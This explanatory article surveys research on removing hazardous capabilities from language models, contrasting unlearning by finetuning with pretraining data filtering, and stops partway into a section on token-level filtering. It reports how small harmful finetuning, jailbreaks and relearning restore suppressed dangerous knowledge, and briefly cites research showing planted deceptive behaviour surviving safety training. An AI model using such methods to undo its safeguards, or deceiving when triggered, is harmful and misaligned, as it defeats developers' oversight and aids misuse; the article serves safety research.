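# Removing harmful capabilities from language models: deep unlearning versus shallow finetuning

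## What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

Machine unlearning is the practice of making a trained machine-learning model lose something it has learned. Engineers first wanted it for deleting personal data. More recently, AI safety researchers have taken it up to remove hazardous knowledge from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from their training text, some of which contains information that could help a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Getting a model to stop displaying such knowledge is fairly easy, but the model may still have it, and much of the research is about whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden.

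### How a model comes to know things

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before and passes the result on. The weights are the numbers that set how much each connection between units counts. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while people use it. Activations are the numbers the units produce while the model processes a particular text, so they change with every word. The model's knowledge is spread across its weights in ways that researchers only partly understand, so no one can remove what it knows about viruses, for example, by deleting a file.

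Training sets a model's weights, and *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how. The weights start at random values. The model makes a prediction about a piece of data, a formula called the loss measures how far off the prediction was, and the training algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Training repeats these steps an enormous number of times, moving to the next piece of data each time. For a language model, the prediction is the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word.

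Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Knowing some virology makes it easier to predict the next word of a virology paper, so the model learns some virology, along with many other subjects. Developers then finetune the model, training it further on far less data to adjust how it behaves, for instance to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. One common form of finetuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. If the judges mark down help with dangerous requests, the model learns to decline those requests.

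A capability is anything someone can get a language model to do with modest effort, whether or not the model does it when asked. A chatbot that refuses a question may answer it after a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the safety training. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its weights, a user can also finetune the refusals away. According to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), training on human feedback discourages unwanted capabilities on common inputs but leaves them intact. A change that stops a model from showing a capability but leaves it in the weights is called suppression.

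### From personal data to dangerous knowledge

The term machine unlearning dates to 2015, when Cao and Yang, two computer scientists at Columbia University, asked in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* how a system could forget a piece of data and everything computed from it. One motive was privacy, because other researchers had shown that a model for dosing the drug warfarin leaked patients' genetic markers. Another was security, since an attacker could slip bad samples into a malware detector's training data, and the detector would then have to forget them. A third was sparing users unwanted recommendations. After a member of the laboratory lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", news about the show kept arriving on his phone, even after he deleted the search.

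Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data works, but it is slow. One detector of malicious JavaScript needed over a day of retraining to forget a single sample. Cao and Yang cut this to under a second by rewriting the learning algorithm so that the model depended only on a few running sums. To forget a sample, they subtracted its contribution from each sum and updated the model.

The law gave researchers a stronger reason to study unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data on certain grounds, such as withdrawal of consent. Deleting a record from a database does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore proposed a strict definition of unlearning. When a model has been trained on a dataset D and one person's data d,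 a method successfully unlearns d if it produces the same distribution of models as training on D alone. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different weights.

This standard is hard to meet with neural networks because each update to the weights depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can work out one record's contribution afterwards and remove it. Bourtoule and colleagues worked around this by splitting the data into separate shards, training a model on each, and combining the models' votes. A deletion request then meant retraining only the model whose shard held the record.

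Knowledge of how to make a weapon fits this scheme badly because it is scattered across papers, textbooks and forum posts, rather than held in a record with an owner, and a developer could hardly list every document that contributed to it. Lee and colleagues therefore treat removing private data and removing capabilities as separate problems. In the privacy version, the data to forget and the data to keep together make up the training set, and the aim is a model equivalent to one trained only on the data to keep. In the capability version, the two sets are examples of what the model should lose and what it should keep, and they need not come from its training data.

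Removing a capability is also harder than removing specific data. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most viable application of unlearning because the target is a specific, identifiable piece of data. A model may regain a capability without recovering any deleted document, if it can rebuild that capability from the harmless knowledge it kept.

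### Casper's agenda

*Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (Casper, 2023) set out a research programme for unlearning as a safety method. Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it on the forum LessWrong on 5 December 2023. The post began by noting that users had kept finding jailbreaks that year, and that small amounts of finetuning had kept undoing the safety training of leading models. Casper argued that this happened because finetuning changes a model's outward behaviour but does little to remove what the model has learned internally.

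Casper instead wanted a safely scoped model, one that knows only what its intended application requires. He denied that this was a covert plea for narrow AI, since an application can require a long list of things. He argued that no system needs to be able to do everything. An image generator, for example, doesn't need to be able to make fake pornography of real people to be useful.

Part of the appeal is protection against failures that nobody has foreseen. Developers can train a model against misuses they have thought of, but they cannot test for the others. If the model lacks abilities outside its job, some of those other failures become impossible. This is the boldest part of the proposal, and it depends on someone being able to specify what the job requires. That seems feasible for a model that sorts insurance claims, but it is much less clear for a general assistant.

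Casper distinguished between passive and active scoping. Passive scoping uses a whitelist, so the model keeps the abilities its task requires and loses, or never acquires, the rest. This can remove dangers nobody listed, but it may also remove many useful abilities. Active scoping uses a blacklist to make the model incapable of particular things, which keeps the model general but protects only against what is on the list. Casper classed curation of the training data as passive, along with distillation, which means training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). He classed direct edits to a trained model's internals as active. In practice, methods don't always fit these categories neatly. A filter that removes papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data and keeps everything else uses a blacklist, even though the model never has to unlearn anything.

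He also sorted what one might want to take out:

- Facts, such as the ingredients and steps for making a weapon.
- Skills, meaning proficiency at a procedure, such as writing certain kinds of code. Casper credits a reader's comment for this one.
- Tendencies, meaning dispositions to behave in some way, such as lying to users or manipulating them.

Facts are the easiest of these to define because a fact relates specific things to each other (the Eiffel Tower is in Paris), so an editor can say what the edit should change. Skills and tendencies are more diffuse. At the time, Casper knew of research on editing facts and on shifting tendencies, but hardly any on editing skills. He expected that the methods might have to differ.

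The most durable part of Casper's post is its list of tests, which he illustrates with a model that should have no knowledge useful to a bioterrorist. In ordinary conversation, this model should fail an exam on making novel pathogens. It should also fail in unusual circumstances, such as when the questions are in a language with little training text, and when users attack it with jailbreaks. Finetuning on a small amount of data should not restore the knowledge, whether that data teaches dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications) or trains the model to be helpful no matter what.

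Putting relevant papers into the prompt should not make the model good at new work in the field either, although Casper thought that retrieving a statement from the papers, or working out what follows from one, was probably fine. The knowledge should also leave no readable traces in the model's activations. Researchers look for these traces with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations to detect what information they contain. It would be worrying if a probe could tell from the activations whether a procedure for making a weapon was likely to work.

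The method has to do all this without side effects. The model should remain a good general assistant and still pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take at the end of secondary school. Casper added that the method should at least work better than a simple prompt telling the model to pretend it knows nothing about bioterrorism.

Two of these demands are hard to meet together. A model that understands biology well enough to help a student will also understand some of a dangerous paper, and it is hard to see how training could prevent that without making the model less useful to the student. The finetuning test is difficult for a different reason. Any capable model can learn virology from enough data, even if it has never been trained on the subject, so "a small amount" has to be defined relative to a baseline.

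### A model that should lose Korean

Lee and colleagues made the comparison using harmless knowledge. They pretrained a small model, with 100 million weights, on two billion tokens of web text, half English and half Korean. They then tried to make it lose Korean and keep English.

The Korean documents are the forget set, the examples of what the model should lose. The English documents are the retain set, the examples of what it should keep. The experimenters measured the model's ability in each language by checking how well it predicted 500,000 tokens of unseen text in that language.

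They also trained an oracle model, a comparison model built from scratch without the unwanted material. It had the same architecture and saw only the billion tokens of English. It shows what perfect removal would look like, because it never had any Korean to remove. (The match is not quite exact, since the oracle saw half as much text overall.)

Suppose an unlearning method has reduced the original model's Korean to nonsense. Its outputs may then look just like the oracle's. The relearning test compares the two models further by finetuning both on Korean and measuring how fast each improves. Lee and colleagues did this for 500 steps at several learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights. At every point they recorded the best Korean performance that any of these runs had reached, reasoning that a real attacker would also try several settings.

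The oracle also learns Korean, starting with no knowledge of it. If the unlearned model learns it faster, its weights still held something that helped, and the method only suppressed the knowledge. If it learns no faster than the oracle, the method removed the knowledge. This comparison gives Casper's finetuning test the threshold it lacked. The threshold is achievable because a model that has lost Korean may still relearn it, as long as it has to start from the beginning. Researchers use a related term, tamper resistance, for how much further training or alteration a safeguard withstands.

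Developers can rarely make this comparison for a large commercial model. To build the oracle, they would have to repeat all of pretraining on perfectly cleaned data, and avoiding that expense is a main reason to try unlearning.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge with WMDP

Testing a model's knowledge of Korean harms nobody, but a public exam on how to build a biological weapon would be a partial manual for building one. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by testing for knowledge that is close to the dangerous material. The benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000.

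The questions stand in for hazardous knowledge in one of three ways. Some cover an earlier step, such as research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, which comes before designing new ones. A model without that knowledge should lack much of what it needs to design new pathogens. Others, including most of the chemistry questions, cover topics just on the safe side of a sensitive boundary. The rest cover a single component, such as one part of a cyberweapon, without describing the whole. The questions lean towards offensive knowledge because Li and colleagues did not want to encourage anyone to remove knowledge of biosafety protocols from models.

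Experts then flagged questions that looked sensitive, and the team dropped them. Two more specialists also screened each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped assess the set against American export controls. Li and colleagues kept the 122 sensitive biology questions removed in the screening private and used them to check the proxy. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr before and after applying their own unlearning method, and both times its accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on the public biology questions. This is decent evidence that the proxy tracks sensitive knowledge, though it comes from one model, one unlearning method and one of the three subjects.

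Random guessing on WMDP scores about 25%, so that is the target for unlearning. Before unlearning, Yi-34B, an open-weight model, scored 75.3% on biology and 49.7% on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues pair WMDP with tests of general ability, chiefly MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, because a method that severely damaged the whole model would also reduce its WMDP score to chance. They used the chemistry questions only for measurement because they were unsure that unlearning the material was worth the loss of general ability.

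The benchmark has since become widely used. Its biology section has about 1,200 questions. *Deep Ignorance*, a filtering study by EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, adopted that section partly because so much unlearning research already used it.

A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that it may know the relevant facts but be unable to reason through the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. They take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. The score alone can't establish this, because a model that has merely stopped giving the right answers scores just as low as one that no longer has the knowledge. Li and colleagues also tested with probes and a jailbreaking attack, but they excluded finetuning after unlearning from their threat model. They reasoned that a company that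 keeps its weights private can always apply unlearning as the last step before it serves the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't ensure this once other people have downloaded the weights.

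## The argument that finetuning hides knowledge instead of removing it

Suppose a developer finetunes a model until it does no better than chance on WMDP. On the argument that Casper and others make, the knowledge is probably still in the weights. The argument has three premises:

1. Finetuning adjusts a model's weights only by way of its outputs.
2. Many different settings of the weights give the same outputs.
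3. Training tends to settle on a setting close to where it began, which leaves the mechanisms from pretraining in place.

If these hold, finetuning usually suppresses a capability without removing it, and a little more training should bring the capability back.

That finetuning works through outputs is close to a definition. The loss depends on what the model predicts, so two sets of weights that give identical predictions on every training example have identical losses, whatever else they contain. The algorithm also stops moving the weights once no small change would lower the loss. When a model already refuses every question about pathogens in its finetuning data, nothing in the loss pushes the algorithm to dismantle the virology underneath. (Some unlearning methods train on the activations as well, so this premise is weaker for them.)

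Image classifiers can behave alike but differ internally. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) applied several unlearning methods to a small vision model and compared the results with a model retrained without the unwanted images. One method came closest to the retrained model's accuracy on the standard tests, but its internal features on the images it was meant to forget were the furthest from the retrained model's. It also showed one of the largest gaps after partial relearning.

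There are reasons to expect a finetuned model to stay close to the pretrained one, though this is an empirical question. Finetuning starts from the pretrained weights, is much shorter than pretraining and usually takes smaller steps. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also commonly penalizes straying from the original model's outputs. Finally, a small change that redirects an output is likely to lower the loss sooner than rebuilding the mechanisms that produce it.

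### Early evidence

The first warning was that a little finetuning could undo safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, finetuned two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on ten harmful examples. They then gave each model 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The share of answers given the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama. Ten examples can hardly teach a model to carry out hundreds of unrelated requests, so the models must already have had most of the abilities.

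Finetuning on harmless data also raised the rate, but by less. After finetuning on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. These results show that refusals are fragile. But developers use refusal training to make a model decline requests, not forget what it knows, so finetuning aimed at removing a capability might still work.

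Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what finetuning does inside a model. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks so that they knew exactly what pretraining had taught. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often a given letter occurred in a string, and the letter was nearly always *a*. They then finetuned it to count *b*, using strings in which *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*. The model could get the right answer either by learning to count *b* or by continuing to count *a* and adding one.

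With a small learning rate, the model kept counting *a*. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons (the network's computing units) let it do its old task again and made it worse at the new one. A simple probe could also read the number of *a*s from the activations. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a small change like this on top of an old mechanism.

They also finetuned the models back towards the original task. If pretraining had included plenty of practice with *b*, the ability to count *a* returned within 100 to 1,000 iterations. If it had included hardly any, recovery took about 3,000. A comparison model that had only learned to count *b* needed 4,500 iterations and a higher learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is fairly modest, and they had built a shortcut into the task, so this is not yet strong evidence about language models.

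Their test with simple English stories is more realistic. Pretraining taught the models to include features such as a plot twist, and finetuning then taught them to leave twists out. Under one finetuning protocol, twists fell to 12% of stories, the same as for a control model whose pretraining contained no twists. The experimenters then trained both to write twists:

| Iterations of training to write twists | Finetuned to avoid twists | Never taught twists |
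|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Almost all the percentages Jain and colleagues report are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests they checked few stories each time. The loss curves are better evidence. The finetuned models' loss fell in just 30 to 300 iterations to a level the controls never reached.

### Where the old mechanisms go

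A wrapper need not be confined to one part of the model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how finetuning made GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model, produce less abusive text. They used direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to reinforcement learning. It trains on pairs of texts, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely.

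Each layer of GPT-2 adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the activations. Each vector makes certain words more likely, and its weight depends on the text so far. Lee, Bai and colleagues identified 128 vectors that promoted toxic words. Finetuning cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed these vectors. Instead, tiny shifts across many layers moved the activations away from the region that triggers the vectors. To confirm this, the researchers made seven of the vectors easier to trigger, and the toxicity score rose back to 0.458.

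In the counting experiments, by contrast, the wrapper was located in a few neurons. Lee, Bai and colleagues suggest that the penalty for deviating from the original model explains the difference. The penalty discourages any large change, so training makes many small changes across the network.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the idea that finetuning adds a thin, detachable filter to a neutral core, arguing that it updates the same weights that encode knowledge and skills, and so produces a different model. This is right about where the changes happen, but finetuning can hide knowledge without adding a separate layer if the old mechanism keeps working somewhere among the altered weights, as it did in GPT-2. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), summarising other recent research, similarly reports that finetuning changes how confidently a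 model responds but not where it stores facts.

Safety training can also be shallow because it affects only the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with the base versions, which had no safety training. On harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed mostly in the first few tokens. Making the base Llama model begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of test requests that got harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

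Training is unlikely to change much beyond the opening of an answer. People who write example answers don't naturally write a harmful opening followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the later text that would be penalized. This is an example of training making the smallest change that meets its objective.

A different training method can suppress unsafe tokens later in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training examples gave about three times the total suppression of unsafe tokens. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This probably makes a model harder to jailbreak, but it is still a change to outputs, and a model could refuse consistently throughout a long answer and still have the knowledge.

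Behaviour that researchers plant on purpose can also persist. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to act deceptively when a trigger appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

### Matching a model that never saw Korean

A defender of finetuning could reply that all these methods were imperfect, and that a model whose outputs were exactly right might also have lost the capability. Lee and colleagues, who built the English and Korean models described earlier, tested this possibility by training the bilingual model to imitate an ideal target, the outputs of the English-only oracle.

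A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token. At each position in a text, the experimenters compared the oracle's probabilities with the bilingual model's and adjusted the bilingual model's weights to shrink the difference. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability the oracle assigns to token x, Q(x) is the probability the model in training assigns to it, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every token.

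The training used both English and Korean text, so the bilingual model learned to reproduce the oracle's good predictions in English and its poor ones in Korean. The divergence fell almost to zero, so the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable.

Lee and colleagues trained a third model to imitate the same oracle on the same texts. It had the same architecture as the bilingual model and differed only in starting from random weights, so it had not learned any language beforehand. It also ended up with nearly the same outputs.

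All three models then went through the 500-step relearning test, which used about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the Korean in the bilingual model's pretraining. The experimenters tried ten learning rates, the highest a thousand times the lowest, and measured progress every five steps. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the model that started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed. The bilingual model was ahead at every learning rate.

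The arithmetic version gave the same result for a skill. A model with 300 million weights learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division from equations and short word problems, mixed with English web text. It correctly answered about 87% of test questions on addition and subtraction, and about the same share on multiplication and division. Its oracle learned only addition and subtraction. The first model was trained to match the oracle's outputs, then trained for 500 steps on multiplication and division. It quickly regained those skills, while the oracle and a control that started from random weights took longer to learn them.

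The arithmetic version also fixes a weakness in the language experiment, where the oracle trained on half as much text as the bilingual model. Here the two models trained for the same number of steps, with extra English text replacing the problems left out of the oracle's training data.

This experiment is the strongest evidence for the argument because it tests finetuning on outputs under the best conditions. Unlearning methods that finetune on outputs are meant to approximate an oracle's behaviour without having one to copy. If copying the oracle almost perfectly leaves the capability recoverable, better examples or a more careful refusal policy are unlikely to remove it. The random-start control is the basis for proposals to use distillation as a remedy.

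The effect may not be the same size in commercial models. The models tested were tiny, and Korean made up half of the bilingual model's pretraining text. Hazardous biology makes up a far smaller share of a commercial model's pretraining text, and it overlaps much more with material the developer wants to keep.

### Stored knowledge or a head start

Fast relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is still in the model. A Spanish speaker who knows no Italian will usually learn it faster than someone who speaks only Japanese. Similarly, a pretrained model might have general features, such as ways of tracking sentence structure, that make a new language easier to learn.

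The oracle controls for features learned from English, since it had those features too and still learned Korean slowly. The random-start model controls for the matching procedure, which exposed the bilingual model to Korean text a second time. The random-start model had the same exposure and gained no comparable advantage. It had also trained on about twice as many tokens as the oracle, so more training doesn't seem to explain the result either. The bilingual model's advantage must come mainly from something it learned from Korean in pretraining.

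The matched model's advantage might still come from something broader than Korean, since learning two languages may give a model features that help with any third one. A researcher could check this by finetuning the matched model and the oracle on Japanese. If the matched model were just as far ahead on Japanese, its advantage would not be specific to Korean.

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) separated knowledge of individual facts from general familiarity. Zhou taught invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and varied how the model encountered each fact across training runs. In one run, the model learned the correct answer. In another, it saw the same names and answers equally often, but never the link between them. In a third, it learned a wrong answer to the same question. The model then trained on about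 3,000 new facts, which made it partly forget the old ones. Finally, Zhou measured how quickly it learned the correct answers.

The model relearned facts faster than it learned new facts whose parts it had already seen. By a rougher calculation, having learned a fact before reduced the updates needed to restore it by about 18%. Having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question doesn't appear to explain the difference. The model had kept a fairly small trace of the particular fact.

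The forgetting in this experiment was incomplete. Before relearning began, the model still leaned towards the answers it had learned, and Zhou had to adjust for this statistically. Only training that severely damaged the model's general ability to predict text produced deeper forgetting. The model also forgot the facts through ordinary training on other facts, so the 18% figure may not apply to deliberate unlearning.

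Other experiments show that fast relearning is common but not inevitable. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with an oracle. Every unlearned model recovered more of the forgotten material than the oracle acquired when the images were photographs of faces, but less when they were handwritten digits. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), models unlearned with two methods showed forgetting in their outputs, but recovered sooner than retrained models after seeing five forgotten examples. A model unlearned with another method did not recover within the test. Researchers therefore need to test for hidden knowledge in each case, even when they have good reason to expect it.

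Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model has to learn. They distinguish eliciting a capability that the model already has from teaching it a new one, and note that the model's initial behaviour may look the same in both cases. Their measure uses the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it. This is ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. After training, they measure the average loss on new examples, L. The excess description length is then:

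EDL = Σ (ℓ − L)

The sum runs over the training examples. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and it estimates how much generally useful information training has added to the model. If finetuning only elicits a capability the model already has, the loss should fall after a few examples, so the total should be small. If the model has to learn the capability from scratch, the loss stays high for longer and the total is larger.

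For the Korean models, this measure could express the bilingual model's advantage in bits. It could not show whether those bits were stored Korean or helpful general features, because Donoway and colleagues define it by the model's predictions, not its internal representations.

That distinction may not matter much to a developer worried about misuse. If a short finetuning run restores a dangerous capability, the risk is the same whether the model had stored it whole or rebuilt it from useful parts. The distinction matters more to anyone trying to find and delete the knowledge, because the parts may also support abilities worth keeping.

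### Whether longer finetuning helps

Another possible reply is that finetuning stops too soon. Training strength does matter. In some of Jain and colleagues' experiments, a higher learning rate changed the model's internal computation when a lower one left it almost intact, as long as the training data did not offer a shortcut. "Thin wrapper" therefore describes ordinary, gentle finetuning better than it describes all finetuning.

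But the oracle-matching experiment used heavy finetuning. Lee and colleagues trained the language models to match the oracle over a full pass through the pretraining data, at the same peak learning rate as in pretraining. They trained the arithmetic models for as many steps as in pretraining, at a higher peak rate. Even this much finetuning, which developers would find extremely expensive, left the capabilities easy to recover.

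Training for longer may do little because the loss causes almost no further change to the weights once the outputs match. Something else has to remove the unused mechanisms. The language experiment used weight decay, which can do this by moving every weight a little towards zero at each step. But at the reported settings, a single pass would have shrunk an unused weight only slightly. A much longer run with stronger decay might remove more, but it could also damage knowledge that the model should keep.

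In Zhou's experiment, further training on other material did not steadily erase the traces either. The relearning advantage was about the same at every point measured between 50 and 250 steps into training on new facts.

Repeated safety training has a similar problem. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, trained models on biased and toxic material and then finetuned them on safe examples. The larger models, with up to 7 billion weights, forgot more of the unsafe material than of the other material they had learned alongside it. But when training alternated between unsafe and safe data, the models immediately recalled what they had seemed to forget.

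Starting suppression earlier may slow relearning more than continuing it for longer. *DETER* (2026) describes suppression that begins during pretraining. It reports that, with the same number of suppression updates, an earlier start became more effective at slowing relearning as models grew larger.

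## The case for filtering the training data

The oracle in the Korean experiment was slow to learn Korean because it had never seen any. The most direct way to put a commercial model in the same position is data filtering, which means removing the dangerous material from its training data before pretraining.

EleutherAI argues for filtering because users keep finding jailbreaks that get around a model's refusals. A model that never learned how to build a bomb is little help to someone who wants to build one, even if it never refuses. This matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor their use or recall the copies once people have downloaded the weights.

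Filtering could also help a company that keeps its weights private, because a jailbreak that got past the company's monitoring would yield less harmful information. EleutherAI does not expect filtering to prevent someone with unlimited good data from finetuning the knowledge back in. It hopes to stop people who can't easily get such data.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

*Deep Ignorance*, the EleutherAI study, is the most detailed public test of this idea. Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper led it, with colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. They filtered out text containing the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test. Because that knowledge is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they could describe most of their method openly.

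The pipeline starts with a list of keywords. Li and colleagues had released two collections of papers with WMDP, one containing the proxy knowledge and one covering general biology. EleutherAI ran 15,231 papers from the proxy collection through a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The team then used the model to check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms that appeared mostly in the general biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flags any document containing at least two of these terms. Matching words takes so little compute that the team could run the list over some 410 million documents, and about 92% were not flagged.

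The list misses little but catches a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set that included web pages, it flagged 98% of the documents with the target knowledge, but only 44% of the flagged documents contained any. The false positives are unsurprising, since the terms include "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics".

A classifier can then review the flagged documents. The team finetuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but dangerous knowledge might also appear in lecture notes or exam questions, so the team had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. They also added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads each document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This low threshold means that the filter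 removes most doubtful cases.

Training had two stages, the first on 500 billion tokens of web text and the second on 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and instructions. EleutherAI's Strong Filter used only the keyword list in both stages and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The Weak Filter was identical in the first stage, but in the second the classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept about half.

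Running both the list and the classifier over all the data added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model, and the Weak Filter added 0.61%. About two-thirds of the 0.83% came from using Llama to produce training examples for the classifier. A developer has to produce these examples only once, so the percentage should be lower for a larger model.

### What the filtered models knew

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) that differed only in their training data. They trained the filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, repeating a little text to replace what the filter had removed.

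WMDP's biology questions are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly without seeing the question. EleutherAI therefore used two stricter versions. The first keeps only the remaining 868 multiple-choice questions. In the second, the experimenters measure the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options, and count the most probable answer as its choice.

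| Filter | Stricter multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored at chance (25%) when the experimenters scored the answers separately. On multiple choice, they scored 9 or 10 points above chance. The extra points might come from test-taking tricks or from biology that the filter missed, and the scores aren't enough to distinguish the two.

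Filtering might also have lowered the scores by removing practice with exam questions. To check this, EleutherAI trained the unfiltered model and the Weak Filter model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples, from which it had removed the relevant biology. Each model gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

The Weak Filter left MMLU almost unchanged, which is impressive for a method that discards one document in twelve. The rise in the general average is less meaningful because nearly all of it comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA seems to be sensitive to small changes in the training data, since scores on it also rose by 8 to 10 points after the multiple-choice practice.

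The models were weak by current standards, which limits what the experiment can show. EleutherAI stopped training the unfiltered model once it passed 50% on the original biology questions, to save the rest of its budget for other runs. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scores 72%. A more capable model might learn more from whatever the filter misses.

### Finetuning the filtered models

EleutherAI then finetuned the models on the kind of material that the filter had withheld. It used the WMDP papers, which include the sources of the exam questions, and trained for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens in two passes over the collection. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's score before any finetuning.

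EleutherAI compared filtering with circuit breaking, which finetunes a trained model so that its activations scramble when a text touches on the unwanted subject. It applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without extra training meant to make the safeguard sturdier. The biology scores of these models returned to the unfiltered model's original level after only a small part of the same finetuning. EleutherAI estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much finetuning as existing safeguards added after pretraining.

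The difference was also clear when the team finetuned the models on harmless data from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. This is the result to expect from the argument about suppression, since the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

The finetuning was small compared with the original training. The share of the training budget was

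305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.055%,

or about one token for every 1,800. Each finetuning run took 17 hours on two graphics processors, 34 processor-hours in all, while training a model took about 15,600. The test therefore shows that a filtered model does not catch up after a further 0.055% of training, and leaves open whether that would be enough to stop a determined attacker.

A perfect filter would produce an oracle model, but any real filter misses some harmful data, so a filtered model falls somewhere between the oracle and an ordinary model.

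The team also tried adding false information by having a language model fill the WMDP papers with errors, then mixing the results into the second stage of training. This slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice questions, but on other measures it was more likely to raise the filtered model's scores than to lower them. EleutherAI suspects that even false biology made the model familiar enough with the subject to help it guess. Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked better, particularly against prompts that contained example questions and answers. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, and the combination also addresses this weakness.

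More recent results differ on how well filtering withstands finetuning. *DETER* combined filtering with occasional pretraining steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model, the resulting one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical finetuning as a model with filtering alone. By contrast, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that finetuning reversed filtering relatively easily. Its models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, so the result may not apply to chatbots, but it is a reason not to assume that filtering is equally durable in every field.

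### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents is crude. A long article about farming may contain two sentences about a disease, and the filter must either discard the article or keep the two sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) proposed removing only the relevant tokens.

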